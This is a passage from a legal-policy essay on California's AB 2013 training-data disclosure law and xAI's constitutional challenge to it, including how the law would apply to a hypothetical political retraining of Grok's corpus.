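California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system released to Californians since January 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. xAI's court filing against the law, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), describes the 12 items the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources and sizes, how they serve the system's purpose, and whether they contain personal information. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces the last two items: the dates when the developer first used the datasets and whether it used synthetic data.

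The most relevant item for the June plan concerns cleaning, processing or other modification of the datasets. The statute requires the developer to give the intended purpose of such changes, and it counts retraining and fine-tuning among the updates that can call for new documentation. xAI would have had to disclose that it had modified its corpus and why. But "to improve accuracy" might have been enough, and Musk would have considered it true. Nor could a reader have checked what happened to a particular news report, since AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

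The table applies the three sets of rules to a completed June 2025 plan.

| What xAI might have to disclose or change | US procurement | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That Grok had rewritten the corpus | If the agency requests training details | Yes, as synthetic data | Yes, as modified and synthetic data |
| The instructions to the rewriter | Perhaps a description, on request | No | Only the purpose of the changes |
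| News sites removed from the corpus | Perhaps, on request | Only by their absence from the domain list | Only by their absence from the sources |
| The new model's weights | No | No | No |
| A test of political slant | On request | No | No |
| The model's political answers | Correct violations or risk the contract | No change required | No change required |

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The following month xAI filed its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company during the case.

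xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. It says that information about the sources, sizes and cleaning of its datasets is a trade secret, and therefore property, because the information is valuable when rivals don't have it and xAI works to keep it secret. Publication would destroy the right to exclude others, which xAI considers the core of that property. xAI gives the example of developers who train a model on legal texts. Many would use the courts' own websites, but one might also use a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, and a rival who learned of this could copy the idea.

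The argument depends on how much detail the law requires. Bonta replied that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers can keep their weights and source code private. Rashkovich's organisation supports California in the case, but the comparison is fair because a label lists ingredients without giving the recipe.

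xAI had also published a limited disclosure "as a precaution" which, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would find this insufficient. Since then, its EU summaries have given a broad size category for the text corpus and named the Grok model that wrote synthetic data. That makes it harder to argue that any public statement on such subjects would destroy the company's advantage, though the exact mixture of sources is still secret and would be much more useful to a rival.

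xAI's third complaint is that the law is too vague. It doesn't define "dataset", and the company claims it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. This is a reasonable complaint, and it matters to the public too, because a 100-word summary would tell readers almost nothing about a political correction.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The ruling was not a final judgement, and he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training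 data disclosure law*, 2026), but a preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. xAI had tried to distinguish AB 2013 from narrower disclosure laws on the ground that AB 2013 requires no case-by-case decision on whether the public needs the information. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. California can enforce the law in the meantime.

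### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, and xAI points out that this includes silence about plain facts. xAI goes further and argues that because training data shapes a model's conclusions, a state that forces a company to reveal its sources is indirectly trying to influence the viewpoints in the model's answers. As evidence of California's motive, it cites a legislative analysis according to which the law would help "identify and mitigate biases". It also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A developer might also drop datasets because it fears that California will consider them biased.

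California's AB 2013 does not restrict a chatbot's political slant. xAI could train Grok on nothing but *National Review* and comply by disclosing it. A law that did restrict slant would face a strong objection. If California required every chatbot to score near the centre on a political questionnaire, officials would have to decide where the centre was, and Gab could no longer offer Arya, its openly conservative chatbot.

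The outcome may depend on how strictly the court reviews the law. Lawfare explains that under strict scrutiny, a state has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and that laws rarely survive this. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual standard for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest. Rational basis is the most lenient standard. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants rational basis, while Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people choosing a model. California's appeal brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls them "classic commercial speech".

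xAI's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about another of Musk's companies. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on their terms of service and moderation policies. Those reports covered how a company treated contested categories such as hate speech, whereas most items in AB 2013 are facts about datasets. The difference favours California, though a question about the purpose of a modification comes closer to a question about opinions.

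xAI also argued that consumers care about how a model performs and learn little from its data. For that, it told the court, they have its model cards, and it cited the Grok 4 Fast card and its test of political bias. In principle this is a good argument, because a sound test of a chatbot's answers would tell a voter more than a list of websites. But the Grok 4.1 card, published two months before the motion, had no such test, and consumers can't rely on one that the company is free to drop.

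The Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that disclosure benefits free speech by helping people make informed decisions, and it urges courts to give governments substantial leeway. xAI's worry about pressure still has some basis, because a hostile official could use a summary to decide which company to investigate, and a company might change its data to avoid the attention.

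The federal procurement order comes closer to government control than AB 2013 does, because agencies can reject a model over its ideological content. Its defenders can reply that the government is only choosing what to buy, and the order cautions against regulating what models do in the private market. A company that depends on federal contracts would find that less reassuring than one with many other customers.

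Transformer reports concern among legal experts that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger AI safety transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Even if California won, it would still be difficult to expose political retraining by law. An effective law would make a company disclose which sources it removed as biased and what it told the rewriter about disputed claims. Those disclosures would reveal the company's opinions on contested subjects, much like the moderation reports in *X Corp.*, so a court would be more likely to apply strict scrutiny. AB 2013 is easier to defend partly because a company can comply without revealing any of this.
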